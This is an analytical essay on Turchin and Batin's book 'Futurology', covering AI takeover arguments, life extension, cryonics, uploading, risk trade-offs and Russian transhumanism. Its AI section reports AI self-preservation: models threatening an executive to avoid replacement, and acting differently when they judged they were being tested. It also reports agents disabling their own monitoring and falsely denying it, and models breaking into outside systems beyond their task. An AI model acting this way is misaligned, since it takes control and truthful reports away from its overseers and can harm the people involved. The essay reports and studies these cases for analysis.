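# Turchin and Batin's "Futurology. 21st Century: Immortality or Global Catastrophe"

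## Artificial intelligence and the other threats to humanity

*Futurology. 21st Century: Immortality or Global Catastrophe* is a Russian-language book by Alexey Turchin, who studies risks to humanity's survival, and Mikhail Batin, who campaigns for research on ageing. The Moscow publisher BINOM brought it out in 2012. Turchin and Batin argue that this century will end in one of two ways. Either people will achieve physical immortality, meaning that a person can exist without limit and fulfil his or her interests, or a global catastrophe will kill all of humanity.

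They expect artificial intelligence to do more than any other technology to determine which of the two it will be. Their argument, in chapter 6 of *Futurology*, starts by defining intelligence as the capacity to optimise the future towards a goal (p. 128). A chess program has some intelligence by this definition, because it can steer the game towards a win from many positions. The definition doesn't require consciousness, emotion or any likeness to a human being. Turchin and Batin's second premise is that greater intelligence brings greater power (p. 130).

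Both premises follow Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who drafted a chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Yudkowsky places human minds in a tiny corner of a huge space of possible "optimization processes". That space also includes natural selection, which produces complex working machinery without a mind. On power, he complains that people hear the word "intelligence" and picture Einstein beside an ordinary person, when they should picture humans beside other animals. Someone who pictures Einstein can believe that intelligence is no match for a gun, overlooking that human intelligence produced guns.

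If intelligence means skill at bringing about chosen futures, then more of it means more power almost by definition, and the second premise adds very little. But skill in one domain may not carry over to the world at large. Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s and have gained no power beyond the board. Turchin and Batin's argument therefore requires a machine with general skill, which they call universal AI, and then a further step to super-AI, a program far stronger than all humanity.

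### Self-improvement and its speed

On page 114, they describe two ways of taking that step. A single AI might improve itself quickly and in one place, with each version better at improving itself than the last. Or humanity's combined intelligence might grow smoothly. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the first idea in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion", as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

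Yudkowsky (2008), in the published version of his chapter, argues that slow progress in AI research does not rule out an intelligence explosion. He compares it to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The physicists piled up uranium and graphite layer by layer, and for a long time nothing much happened. The reaction died away as long as each fission set off fewer than one further fission on average. Once the average passed one, the reaction grew by itself, at a pace set by the neutrons rather than by the physicists' work. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine the same difference in AI, between one improvement leading on average to 0.9994 further improvements and one leading to 1.0006.

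He is right about the threshold. If each improvement leads to an average of 0.9994 more, the chain stops after a total of 1/(1 − 0.9994), or about 1,667 improvements, while at 1.0006 it never ends. But at 1.0006 the rate of improvement takes about 1,155 rounds to double, so the speed of the explosion depends on how long a round takes. If a round means a program editing a few lines of its own code, the doubling could be quick. If it means designing experiments, waiting for chips and running a long training job, the doubling could take many years. The reactor shows that a threshold can exist, but it gives no reason to think that AI research is above it or that the rounds are short.

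The economist Robin Hanson has made the most developed objection to a fast local takeover, in a debate with Yudkowsky collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson thinks that ability comes mostly from many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, which a whole economy builds up and trades, so a project working alone would have to outdo everyone else at almost everything. He also argues that farming and industry both sped up economic growth enormously without letting one small group take over the world. Yudkowsky replies that these are poor precedents because no earlier innovator could redesign the brain that did the innovating.

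So far events look more like Hanson's picture. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, so some of the feedback that Good described has begun, but several companies remain close together at the front. For now, this favours the smooth route on page 114 over the local one. It is only weak evidence about higher levels of ability, since a threshold gives little warning, so Turchin and Batin were sensible to keep both routes open.

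A more basic doubt comes from Roger Penrose, the British mathematical physicist, who has long argued that human understanding involves something no computer program can reproduce. Turchin and Batin do not dispute this, but reply that a dangerous AI needs neither consciousness nor creativity (pp. 121–122). The point about consciousness seems right and follows from their definition, since a program that finds effective actions is dangerous whether or not it has any experiences. The point about creativity is weaker. A machine that could only repeat known moves would lose to people who invent new ones, so the takeover scenario requires a machine that can also invent them, whether or not Penrose would call that creativity.

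### The friendliness problem

On pages 123–125, Turchin and Batin ask how anyone could make a powerful AI safe, assuming one is possible. They take the question from Yudkowsky, along with the term "Friendly" AI, which means a powerful AI whose goals are good for people and stay that way. Their bibliography includes *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, in which Yudkowsky tried to describe the design features and cognitive architecture that such an AI would need.

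The first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Turchin and Batin object that the law is useless until somebody defines harm. For example, the definition would have to account for surgeons, who cut people open to treat them. Smokers, climbers and soldiers expose themselves to danger on purpose, and a robot that strictly applied the clause about inaction might lock them all indoors.

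A machine that simply obeys orders is no safer, because an order leaves out nearly everything that the person giving it takes for granted. Turchin and Batin give the example of a machine told to compute pi. The digits never end, so neither does the task. More processors produce more digits, and the Earth contains a lot of material for making processors. The machine therefore turns the planet into computers and kills the people on it as a side effect, without malfunctioning or intending any harm.

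Yudkowsky has an example that is harder to dismiss as a silly order nobody would give, because in it the designers try to supply a kind goal. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested in 2001 that engineers could train machines to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language, then reward the machines for producing it. Yudkowsky points out that a picture of a smiley face might satisfy the same recogniser. While the machine is weak, it can only make people smile by doing useful things for them, so every test goes well. Once it is strong enough, it could cover the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces. Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky's analogy does not hold for reinforcement learning in general. By then he had already replaced his proposal with a 2004 version in which people's agreement plays a part. The example fits modern AI better than the pi machine does, because developers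 now mostly shape goals through training and hardly ever write them out as a single command.

The last requirement is that good goals must survive self-improvement. A program that rewrites itself thousands of times could damage the goals its makers gave it in any of those rewrites. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro offers some reassurance in a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). He describes a machine's goals as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is. A future version with a different utility function would, by the machine's present one, spend its whole existence doing the wrong things, so a capable machine should check its own changes with great care. Omohundro admits odd exceptions, such as a machine that gains by making a credible threat of revenge part of its goals, but he expects machines to preserve their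 goals in nearly all cases.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a text from Omohundro's site Self-Aware Systems, describes a chess robot that resists being made to play checkers as well as chess, since it would then play less chess. A machine would protect a mistaken goal as firmly as a good one. Its makers might therefore have to get the goal right before the machine is strong enough to resist correction.

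### Three comforting beliefs, and the record of 2025 and 2026

Turchin and Batin reject the beliefs that people can always switch off a dangerous AI, that it is harmless without access to networks, and that intelligence is kind by nature.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argues that a chess machine would resist being switched off because it can't play chess while it is off. If the machine would otherwise play 1,000 more games, a 10 per cent chance of being unplugged now reduces the expected number by 100. Any action that removes this threat and sacrifices fewer than 100 games scores better than doing nothing, so the machine has a reason to resist even if it has no fear of death.

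On page 199, Turchin and Batin slightly misreport Omohundro, crediting him with the idea that the drive for self-protection may displace a machine's other goals. In his talk, self-protection serves the original goal, which the machine keeps. This difference matters in practice because if survival could displace every other goal, even a well-designed AI might come to care only about itself. In Omohundro's account, the danger lies in the original goal and what follows from it, so designers know where to put their effort.

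Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, rejects the whole line of thought. It argues that an optimiser's goals mean nothing outside the space it searches. A chess program searches through chess moves, and pulling a plug is not a chess move. This is correct for chess programs, and Omohundro's favourite example is a poor one. The objection is much weaker for a system that chooses among emails, file operations and commands to other computers, because its search space can include the off switch or the message that leads to someone using it.

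*Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, June 2025) describes an experiment with 16 models from several developers. In one scenario, the researchers gave a model control of an invented company's email account, where it read that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96 per cent of trials. In a separate version, it did so in 55 per cent of cases when it stated that the situation was real, but in under 7 per cent when it stated that it was in a test. The researchers designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so these figures are a poor guide to ordinary use. The experiment does show that a current model can act to prevent its own replacement even when nobody has programmed it to protect itself.

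"OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring" (ABC News, October 2026) reports OpenAI's account of two incidents during real work in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought the agents might have been harmlessly over-persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

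The book's discussion of isolating AI from networks draws on Yudkowsky's AI-box role-play, in which he played a confined AI over a text link and in some games talked the other player into letting him out. "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models did not need to persuade anyone to let them out, because a configuration error had connected them to the internet, although the staff had told them that they were in a simulation. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in those four cases.

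Yudkowsky argues that people expect AI to be naturally kind only because every powerful intelligence they have ever met was human. He adds that two AI designs may differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. The incidents Anthropic describes fit this reasonably well. They look much more like a small-scale version of the pi machine, with a system continuing its task past the point where a sensible person would stop, than like malice. But none of these models rewrote itself into a super-AI, and none is known to have kept one secret aim for months. The incidents support Turchin and Batin on badly fitting goals and deception, but provide much less evidence about a takeover of the world.

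### The authors' ideal AI

Up to this point the chapter is largely a clear account in Russian of other people's arguments. Turchin and Batin then add their own preference about the outcome. They favour merging people into one intelligence, and they imagine AI as a caring environment or an ideal state that people would live inside (pp. 123, 133–134).

The idea of a caring environment assumes that the problem is already solved. To care for people, the environment must already have a correct understanding of what is good for them and must keep it through every upgrade, and pages 123–125 show that both are hard. The idea may be useful as a picture of success, since engineers need to know what they are aiming at, but it includes no method for getting there.

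The ideal state has a further problem, which Yudkowsky had already raised when he warned against programming an AI to carry out any political system. A programmer who wants people to be happy may believe that a certain system would achieve this. If that belief is false, an AI ordered only to build the system will keep building it, because the programmer never gave it the goal of making people happy. Turchin and Batin could reply that by an ideal state they mean whatever arrangement serves people best. Someone would then have to define "best", which raises the same problem as the missing definition of harm in Asimov's laws.

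Merging people is the more interesting proposal. It begins with beings who already have human goals, so nobody has to write those goals into code. But people disagree, and a joint mind would need a rule for settling disagreements. Omohundro's talk includes a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore circles forever, wasting time and energy. Majority voting can produce the same circle even when each voter's preferences are consistent. If one person ranks the cities Memphis, New York, Chicago, another ranks them New York, Chicago, Memphis, and a third ranks them Chicago, Memphis, New York, then each of the traveller's preferences wins by two to one. A merged humanity could avoid this only by choosing some other rule for combining wishes, and choosing that rule is a large part of the friendliness problem. Merging also belongs to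 the smooth route on page 114, and if a single AI improves quickly and alone, it will arrive before the merger does.

### The wider catalogue of risks

In chapter 9 (pp. 195–208), Turchin and Batin place AI among the other things that could kill everyone. They credit the classification of such risks to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that accelerating technology was bringing humanity to a critical phase, in which nanotechnology and machine intelligence would join older threats such as nuclear war. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of existential risk studies, Beard and Torres describe the field's first wave as openly transhumanist and techno-utopian. Turchin and Batin's catalogue belongs to that wave, which treated the same inventions as the source of both the greatest hopes and the greatest dangers.

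Turchin and Batin see self-replication as the common feature of the new threats. The idea goes back to Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who argued in *Wired* magazine in 2000 that engineered organisms, robots and nanomachines differ from earlier weapons because they can make copies of themselves. A bomb goes off once, and its makers need a factory to produce another. The starting amount of anything that copies itself hardly matters, because after 33 doublings one copy has become more than eight billion, about one for every person alive. Software also fits the pattern, since copying a program costs almost nothing.

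Turchin and Batin rank biotechnology as the most mature of these dangers. That was a fair judgement in 2012, when biologists could already alter organisms that reproduce, while super-AI and self-copying nanomachines were still theoretical. AI is now much closer to biotechnology in maturity, so the ranking is one of the more dated parts of the chapter.

The book also lists natural disasters, but the human past suggests that they add little to the danger in any one century. *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1 per cent chance of wiping out the species in each century, the odds of surviving this long would be about two in a billion. This argument needs some caution, because only a species that had survived could make it. Still, it is hard to argue that natural risks are comparable to those from the new technologies.

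Turchin and Batin also warn of unforeseen consequences, perhaps the most important item because it covers catastrophes that nobody intends. Yudkowsky similarly argues that few people would press a button they knew would destroy the world, so the person to worry about is the one who is confident that it does something else.

The book defines a global catastrophe as one that kills all of humanity. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, distinguishes extinction from the broader class of existential risks, which also includes collapse without recovery and some stranger outcomes in which people survive. When Turchin and Batin were writing, estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for total existential risk this century were fairly typical. Such a figure is an upper limit on the chance of extinction, so applying it unchanged to the book's narrower definition overstates the danger. The estimates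 are also matters of judgement. Yudkowsky notes that AI has no actuarial record like the one astronomers use to estimate the small annual probability of an asteroid strike.

Turchin and Batin warn on page 197 that a global remedy for these risks can itself become a global risk, a point that deserves more attention than they give it. The further a remedy reaches, the fewer places remain outside it if it goes wrong. For example, a worldwide surveillance system might catch someone preparing a weapon, but it might also give a future tyrant control of every country at once.

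By that rule, the caring AI of chapter 6 is about the riskiest remedy anyone could propose. It would reach everywhere, and so would any flaw in its goals. If Omohundro is right about goal preservation, it would also resist having that flaw corrected. The book's one serious defence is that a world without such a guardian might be worse, with many competing AIs and self-replicating weapons and nobody able to stop them. Which danger is greater depends on whether people could check an AI's goals before handing it control. In the 2026 cases, the developers learned how their systems would behave only after the fact.

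## Immortality and its conflict with safety

Turchin and Batin want powerful technology despite its dangers because they want people to stop dying. Chapter 8 of *Futurology* sets out five steps toward this goal (p. 156). Life expectancy first rises to 90–100 years, then to hundreds or thousands. Uploading, or copying the information in a brain into a computer, extends it to millions. In the fourth step a person lives as long as the universe, and in the fifth without limit.

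These steps are very unevenly spaced. An adult's yearly risk of dying doubles about every eight years, so a drug that halved the risk at every age would give an 80-year-old the risk of a 72-year-old. That would add about eight years of life, perhaps enough for the first step. To add a century this way, a drug would have to divide the risk at every age by almost 6,000. Living a thousand years therefore requires medicine that stops the doubling.

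Accidents would still kill people who no longer aged. Bostrom (2026) calculates in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people who kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, would live for 1,400 years on average. An average lifespan of a million years would require a yearly risk of death of one in a million, which is hard to imagine for a body and easier to imagine for software with backup copies.

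Unlimited existence is harder still, because any fixed yearly risk of death, however small, makes death certain eventually, so the risk has to keep shrinking. If it were 1 per cent in the first century and halved every century after that, the risks would add up to only 2 per cent, leaving about a 98 per cent chance of never dying. Nobody could achieve this alone, since a war or a runaway machine would destroy the backups too. This is the best argument for Turchin and Batin's claim that the immortality of a person and that of civilisation are one task (p. 196).

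Turchin and Batin advise the reader to live until about 2050 and benefit from whatever exists by then (p. 191). Someone who was 40 in 2012 will be 78 in 2050, while someone who was 60 will need a good deal of luck to reach 98. Success depends on what the British gerontologist Aubrey de Grey calls "longevity escape velocity", when medicine adds more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy each year. The trend so far is discouraging. S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues found in 2024 that gains in life expectancy had mostly slowed since 1990 in the longest-lived countries, where the average is still only about 85.

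### Drugs, repairs and new organs

Rapamycin, a drug given to transplant patients, is one of the book's better examples. Turchin and Batin credit it with extending the lives of old mice by about 10 per cent. David Harrison and colleagues reported in 2009 that mice started on the drug at 20 months, late middle age for a mouse, lived 9 to 14 per cent longer by one measure of maximum lifespan. In 2025 a group at the Max Planck Institute for Biology of Ageing achieved an increase of about 30 per cent by combining rapamycin with a cancer drug, trametinib. No trial has shown that rapamycin lengthens human life. Even if the full 10 per cent carried over to humans, it would add about eight years.

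De Grey's own programme, SENS (Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence), is more ambitious. He treats ageing as seven kinds of accumulated damage, such as lost cells and waste that cells can't break down, and proposes to repair each kind periodically. The approach is attractive because repairing damage doesn't require understanding everything that causes it. In 2005, 28 researchers on ageing objected that none of his proposed therapies had lengthened the life of any organism. One has since done so. In 2016 a team at the Mayo Clinic cleared worn-out "senescent" cells from genetically modified mice, which then lived about a quarter longer. But in 2020 a drug meant to clear such cells from arthritic human knees did no better than a placebo.

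Turchin and Batin expected laboratories to build kidneys, livers and hearts within ten years (p. 164), but by December 2026 no hospital was routinely transplanting any of these lab-built organs. Surgeons have made more progress with organs from gene-edited pigs. Tim Andrews, from New Hampshire, lived with a pig kidney for 271 days in 2025 before his doctors had to remove it.

On the same page they present the Italian surgeon Paolo Macchiarini's windpipe transplants as a success. Macchiarini seeded donor windpipes, and later plastic ones, with patients' own stem cells. All three patients who received plastic windpipes from him in Sweden died. A Swedish appeal court sentenced him in 2023 to two and a half years in prison for gross assault against them, and *The Lancet* has retracted his reports on both kinds of windpipe. Turchin and Batin wrote before the scandal broke, but they could have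 noticed that the evidence consisted mainly of a surgeon's early reports on his own patients.

The monkey diet study on page 162 has held up somewhat better. Wisconsin researchers gave rhesus monkeys about 30 per cent less food, and by 2009 age-related diseases had killed 13 per cent of them, against 37 per cent of the monkeys that ate freely. A second American study reported in 2012 that a similar diet did not lengthen life. The two teams compared their data in 2017 and traced much of the disagreement to the comparison groups. Those in Wisconsin ate as much as they liked of a sugary diet, whereas those in the second study ate healthier food in measured portions. Eating less probably helps monkeys, but part of the Wisconsin result may be due to overeating in the comparison group.

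The promise of 20 extra years from health monitoring (p. 168) is the hardest to defend. Olshansky and colleagues calculated in 1990 that ending all deaths from circulatory disease, cancer and diabetes would add about 15 years to American life expectancy. Monitoring can only find such diseases earlier. A 2019 Cochrane review of general health checks, which pooled data on deaths from trials with more than 230,000 people, found no effect on the overall death rate. Constant measurement by sensors might do better than occasional checkups, but it could hardly add more years than eliminating the diseases would.

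### Cryonics and uploading

Cryonics is the fallback for people who will not live until 2050. Technicians cool the body or brain of someone who has just died to about −196 °C, using chemicals that make water turn into a glass-like solid instead of ice, which would tear the cells. They can't revive anyone, but they are betting that the structures that hold memory and character will survive until somebody can. In 2023 researchers at the University of Minnesota stored rat kidneys this way for up to 100 days, then warmed and transplanted them, and the kidneys worked. A human brain weighs about a thousand times as much as a rat kidney, and large organs are much harder to cool and warm evenly.

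Besides good preservation, waking up requires the storage company to survive, revival to become possible, and somebody to want to do it. If each of these four conditions had an even chance, independently of the others, the odds of waking up would be about 6 per cent. That may still be worth the price to someone who otherwise has no chance. Customers also have a strong interest in the survival of civilisation, since nobody would be revived after a global catastrophe.

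Uploading needs a far more detailed record of the brain. In 2024 an international consortium published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. The human brain has about 86 billion, or about 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram is also only a first step. Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of a small worm in 1986, but decades later they were still struggling to reproduce its behaviour from the map, which does not show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes. Uploading may still be possible, and AI may greatly speed up the work, but in 2026 it was a long way from any medical use.

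### Is the copy you?

Living longer than a thousand years depends on whether an upload would be the same person as the original. Turchin and Batin hold that a past copy of me is not me but a future copy is, and that anyone who denies the identity of copies must believe in a soul (p. 186). Presumably they reason that if a physically identical copy isn't the same person, the difference must be something non-physical.

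The reply is that two things can match in every detail and still be two things. Two new coins from the same mint are distinct, though neither has a soul. They differ in where each has been, which is an ordinary physical fact. A philosopher who thinks that a person is a particular living brain or body can therefore say that the upload is not the original person, because it has a different history. Bernard Williams made the sharpest argument for this view in the 1950s. If a process can make one perfect copy, it can make two, and they can't both be the original because they are distinct from each other.

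The contrast between past and future copies also has a problem. Suppose a machine copies Anna at noon without harming her. At breakfast the copy is in her future, so it will be her, but by dinner it is in her past and so isn't her, even though it has done nothing in between that could change who it is.

Turchin and Batin could keep most of what they want by giving up the word "identity". Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is the continuation of memory, character and intention, whether or not the result is strictly the same person. On that view, Anna at breakfast has reason to care about both of the people who will exist at dinner, even though they will then live separate lives. This is a serious position about what people should care about, but someone who cares about staying alive in the ordinary sense is not making a mistake about physics.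 For that person, uploading leaves behind a very good replica. Replacing neurons one at a time might satisfy people who hold either view, since the brain would never stop working, but it would be even harder than a scan.

### Would an endless life be worth having?

Turchin and Batin answer objections about overpopulation, boredom, stagnation and inequality on pages 188–190. Arithmetic supports their answer on overpopulation. If nobody died and every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the last, and the total would level off at twice the starting population. With two children per couple, the population would keep growing by a full generation about every thirty years. The argument's weak point is that people who stayed young for centuries might not stop at one child.

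How much life extension would worsen inequality depends largely on which treatment works. Rapamycin is an old drug that is fairly cheap to make, while a course of replacement organs could stay out of reach for most of the world. Stagnation is a more serious worry, especially in politics, because some rulers leave power only when they die. In September 2025, a live microphone in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin telling Xi Jinping that repeated organ transplants might let people live ever longer. Science has a milder version of the problem. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found in 2019 that after an eminent life scientist died early, outsiders published markedly more in that scientist's field. Retirement rules could address the problem among professors, but dictators can ignore such rules.

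Williams made boredom the most difficult objection to immortality. In a 1973 essay he discussed Elina Makropulos, a woman in a play by Karel Čapek who has been 42 for three hundred years and no longer cares about anything. Williams argued that if her character stays the same, she will eventually exhaust everything that can interest someone with that character. If it changes enough to keep life fresh, it is unclear why she should care now about the person she would become. Turchin and Batin define physical immortality as including the fulfilment of a person's interests, so they need an answer to both possibilities.

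People change a great deal between 10 and 70 without feeling that they have become someone else, and many pleasures bear repeating. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence against the idea that people have had enough of life by 80, but it is little evidence of how they would feel at 8,000. In any case, a treatment for ageing would not oblige anyone to live forever.

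In *Time and Eternity in the Project "Russia 2045"*, the Russian philosopher Andrei Voronin (2015) criticizes a different Russian immortality project and rejects the whole goal. He argues that eternity is a value people find in love, devotion and care, and has nothing to do with endless time. He may be right about what "eternity" means, but people must be alive to love and care for each other, so his point is a better argument against boasting about eternity than against curing diseases of old age.

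### What infinite value does to a choice

Turchin and Batin say on page 17 that life has infinite value, so nobody should discount it by counting later years for less than earlier ones. Infinite value makes it impossible to choose between risks. One per cent and 99 per cent of infinity are both infinite, so a plan with a 1 per cent chance of immortality and a 99 per cent chance of extinction comes out exactly as good as a plan with the odds reversed. If each life has infinite value, one death is also as bad as eight billion.

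Even when lifespans are finite, the acceptable risk rises as the possible gain in years grows. Bostrom compares never launching superintelligence, which leaves people with 40 more years on average, with launching it now, which either kills everyone or gives them 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching gives more expected years when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so any risk below about 97 per cent is acceptable. The table extends this calculation to longer lives and adds a version in which each year counts 3 per cent less than the one before.

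| Average years left after success | Highest acceptable risk, no discounting | Highest acceptable risk, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33% | 15% |
| 1,400 | 97% | 44% |
| 1 million | 99.996% | 45% |
| Unlimited | Anything short of certainty | 45% |

With discounting, even an endless life is worth only about 33 present years, so the acceptable risk stops rising at 45 per cent. Turchin and Batin therefore have the logic backwards, because an endless life has infinite value only to someone who has already refused to discount it. It is reasonable to refuse, since a year of life in 2100 will matter as much to the person living it as a year does now. But then something else has to limit the value of an endless life. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them at once, which suggests that they value each added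 year less as the total grows.

### How fast to go

Turchin and Batin would remove most restrictions on progress but keep safety assessment (p. 104). This could be harmful even if immortality and survival really are one task, because the two goals can still conflict over the next few decades. More people die with each year of delay, but hurrying may raise the danger.

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, out of a world population of about 8.2 billion. Suppose that fast progress ends ageing and disease in 2045 with a 12 per cent risk of extinction, while slower progress does so in 2055 with a 6 per cent risk. About 620 million people would die during the extra decade, while the lower risk would save about 490 million on average, so the fast plan saves more people. If the slower plan cut the risk to 2 per cent, the lower risk would save 820 million on average, and the slower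 plan would be better. A year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. The example slightly overstates the case for speed because it assumes that the new medicine would prevent every death.

Bostrom has a more careful model of the same choice. He lets the risk fall steadily as safety research advances and asks how long people should wait. The answer is

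t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. If it starts at 50 per cent, the wait is about nine years. Bostrom concludes that long delays make sense only when the danger is very high and safety work is neither very fast nor very slow.

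To get an average of 40 remaining years, he makes the simplifying assumption that everyone has the same yearly risk of death, 2.5 per cent. That would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the number implied by his own figure of 170,000 a day. Most people alive today are at low risk now and will be at high risk decades from now, so a short delay would lead to far fewer deaths than his model suggests. With the real death rate of about 0.75 per cent, the same formula gives a wait of about eleven years instead of eight months. The true answer is a little shorter, about a decade, because today's population will die faster as it ages.

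Individuals' interests also differ by age. An 80-year-old American has about a 5 per cent chance of dying within a year, and a healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07 per cent chance. If both care only about their own survival, the 80-year-old should accept a year's delay only if it cuts the risk by at least about five percentage points, while the 20-year-old should accept it for a cut of about 0.07 points. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, similarly warns that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should. *Futurology* asks readers to organise their lives around being alive in 2050 (p. 191), and people who have done that have a personal stake in speed.

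All these sums count only people who are alive now, and the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for this in *Full speed ahead!*. If one future generation as big as the present one counts equally, the gain in safety needed to justify a year's delay falls by half. With 99 such generations it falls to less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Bostrom acknowledges the restriction. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he writes that he left the analysis of extinction risk to future work that may never happen, and in the discussion of the paper he says that he would not argue that his stance is the correct one. Häggström still objects, because policymakers may read the conclusion and skip the conditions. Turchin and Batin can't restrict the count this way, because they want civilisation itself to be immortal.

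Häggström also objects that nobody has asked the people whose lives are at stake. He thinks most of them would refuse a substantial risk of dying in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. His objection applies to *Futurology* too, because a developer who launches a superintelligence, unlike a person who signs up for cryonics, gambles with everyone's life.

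The most promising way to ease this conflict is to advance some technologies faster than others. Bostrom notes that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, without superintelligence, they would lose less from 50 years of extra safety work than they would from 10 years of waiting today. Faster research on ageing would thus reduce the harm from delaying AI. Bostrom doubts that medicine will advance this quickly, because clinical trials take years and treatments then take more years to reach most of the world. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delay has another drawback, because a safe superintelligence could reduce the dangers from synthetic biology and nanotechnology. Waiting therefore lowers the total risk only if AI is a large enough part of it. He recommends promoting safer technologies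 ahead of dangerous ones.

That is a better rule than the one on page 104. A rapamycin trial can harm the people who take part, so removing needless obstacles to it risks little and might save many lives. Because a self-improving AI could harm everyone, safety there depends almost entirely on the exception Turchin and Batin make for safety assessment. That exception works only if the assessors have the power to stop a launch, including one that promises to cure ageing.

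## The book's place in Russian transhumanism and risk research

Campaigners for longer lives and people who warn about human extinction have mostly worked in separate organisations, and *Futurology* has one author from each group. Alexey Turchin was the expert on global risks in the Russian Transhumanist Movement, whose members think people should use technology to overcome ageing, death and other biological limits. Mikhail Batin, a businessman and former regional politician, founded the Science for Life Extension foundation to promote research on ageing, and Turchin has served as its vice-president.

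Their circle was small and its organisations overlapped. People from the Movement founded Russia's first cryonics company, KrioRus, in 2005, because they wanted to freeze themselves and their relatives. Danila Medvedev, a founder of the Movement, chaired the company's board. The media entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov started a separate project, "Russia 2045", in February 2011. It later became the 2045 Initiative, which aimed to move human minds into artificial bodies.

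Anya Bernstein, a Harvard anthropologist, spent a year and a half among these groups for her book *The Future of Immortality* (2019). In Eugene Kuchinov's interview *Anya Bernstein*, she says she expected Russian cryonics to resemble the American kind, whose mostly libertarian customers talk about investment and insurance, but the Russians usually froze relatives first, and even pets. They told her that preservation ought to be a state programme open to everyone and that they ran a business only because poor conditions forced them to. They also sent her to meet the followers of Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century librarian who wanted humanity to resurrect everyone who had ever died.

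*Can Anthropology Look to the Future?*, a review in *Public Books*, compares Bernstein's study with Abou Farman's book on American transhumanists and finds two similar but distinct movements. The difference helps explain *Futurology*. Nobody can buy private protection from a global catastrophe the way a rich person can buy an individual cryonics contract, so people who already thought of survival as a shared task could take up the subject of extinction more easily.

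### Two subjects in one book

Turchin brought his knowledge of catastrophic risk to the book. He had translated English-language work on risk into Russian, and his *Structure of the global catastrophe* (2008) surveyed the ways humanity could die out this century. The Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, included that book in its list of publications. Batin had written about ageing and had experience in campaigning. He won a seat in the Kostroma regional parliament in 2004 and became head of the region's trade union federation a year later.

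Discussing life extension and extinction risk together makes the case for each more persuasive. If the risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year, someone with 40 years to live has about a 4 per cent chance of dying that way, which is easy to ignore, but someone who would otherwise live another 1,000 years has a 63 per cent chance. The prospect of a much longer life thus turns extinction from a distant worry about humanity into a personal one. It also gives people who worry about extinction something to look forward to.

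Chapter 11 (pp. 231–242) contains Batin and Turchin's account of transhumanism and a manifesto, so they were recruiting as well as forecasting. In its English description of *Futurology. XXI Century* (2012), the publisher says openly that the book's purpose is to "impel the reader to act". In its own manifesto, Itskov's movement complained that humanity had become a consumer society and was losing its sense of direction, and called for technology that would improve people themselves as well as their surroundings.

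Alexander Nikiforov (2021), a philosopher at the Russian Academy of Sciences, sets out Itskov's timetable in *What Future Awaits Humanity?*. Engineers were to build an artificial copy of the human body by 2020 and one that could hold a transplanted brain by 2025. A body that could receive a person's consciousness would follow by 2035, and a hologram by 2045. 2025 has passed, and no surgeon has put a living human brain into an artificial body. Turchin and Batin were wiser to spread their hopes over several technologies, but they still got dates wrong, as their forecast of lab-grown organs shows.

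Turchin and Batin disagreed with their own movement about merging people into a single intelligence. They favour it, but Bernstein told Kuchinov that Russian transhumanists rejected a similar proposal called NeuroNet, a kind of hive in which minds could merge. She thinks this attachment to the unique individual is very Christian, even though it comes from atheists. It is also a practical problem for the book's ideal AI, because many of the people who most want to live forever want to remain themselves.

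### Turchin's later work

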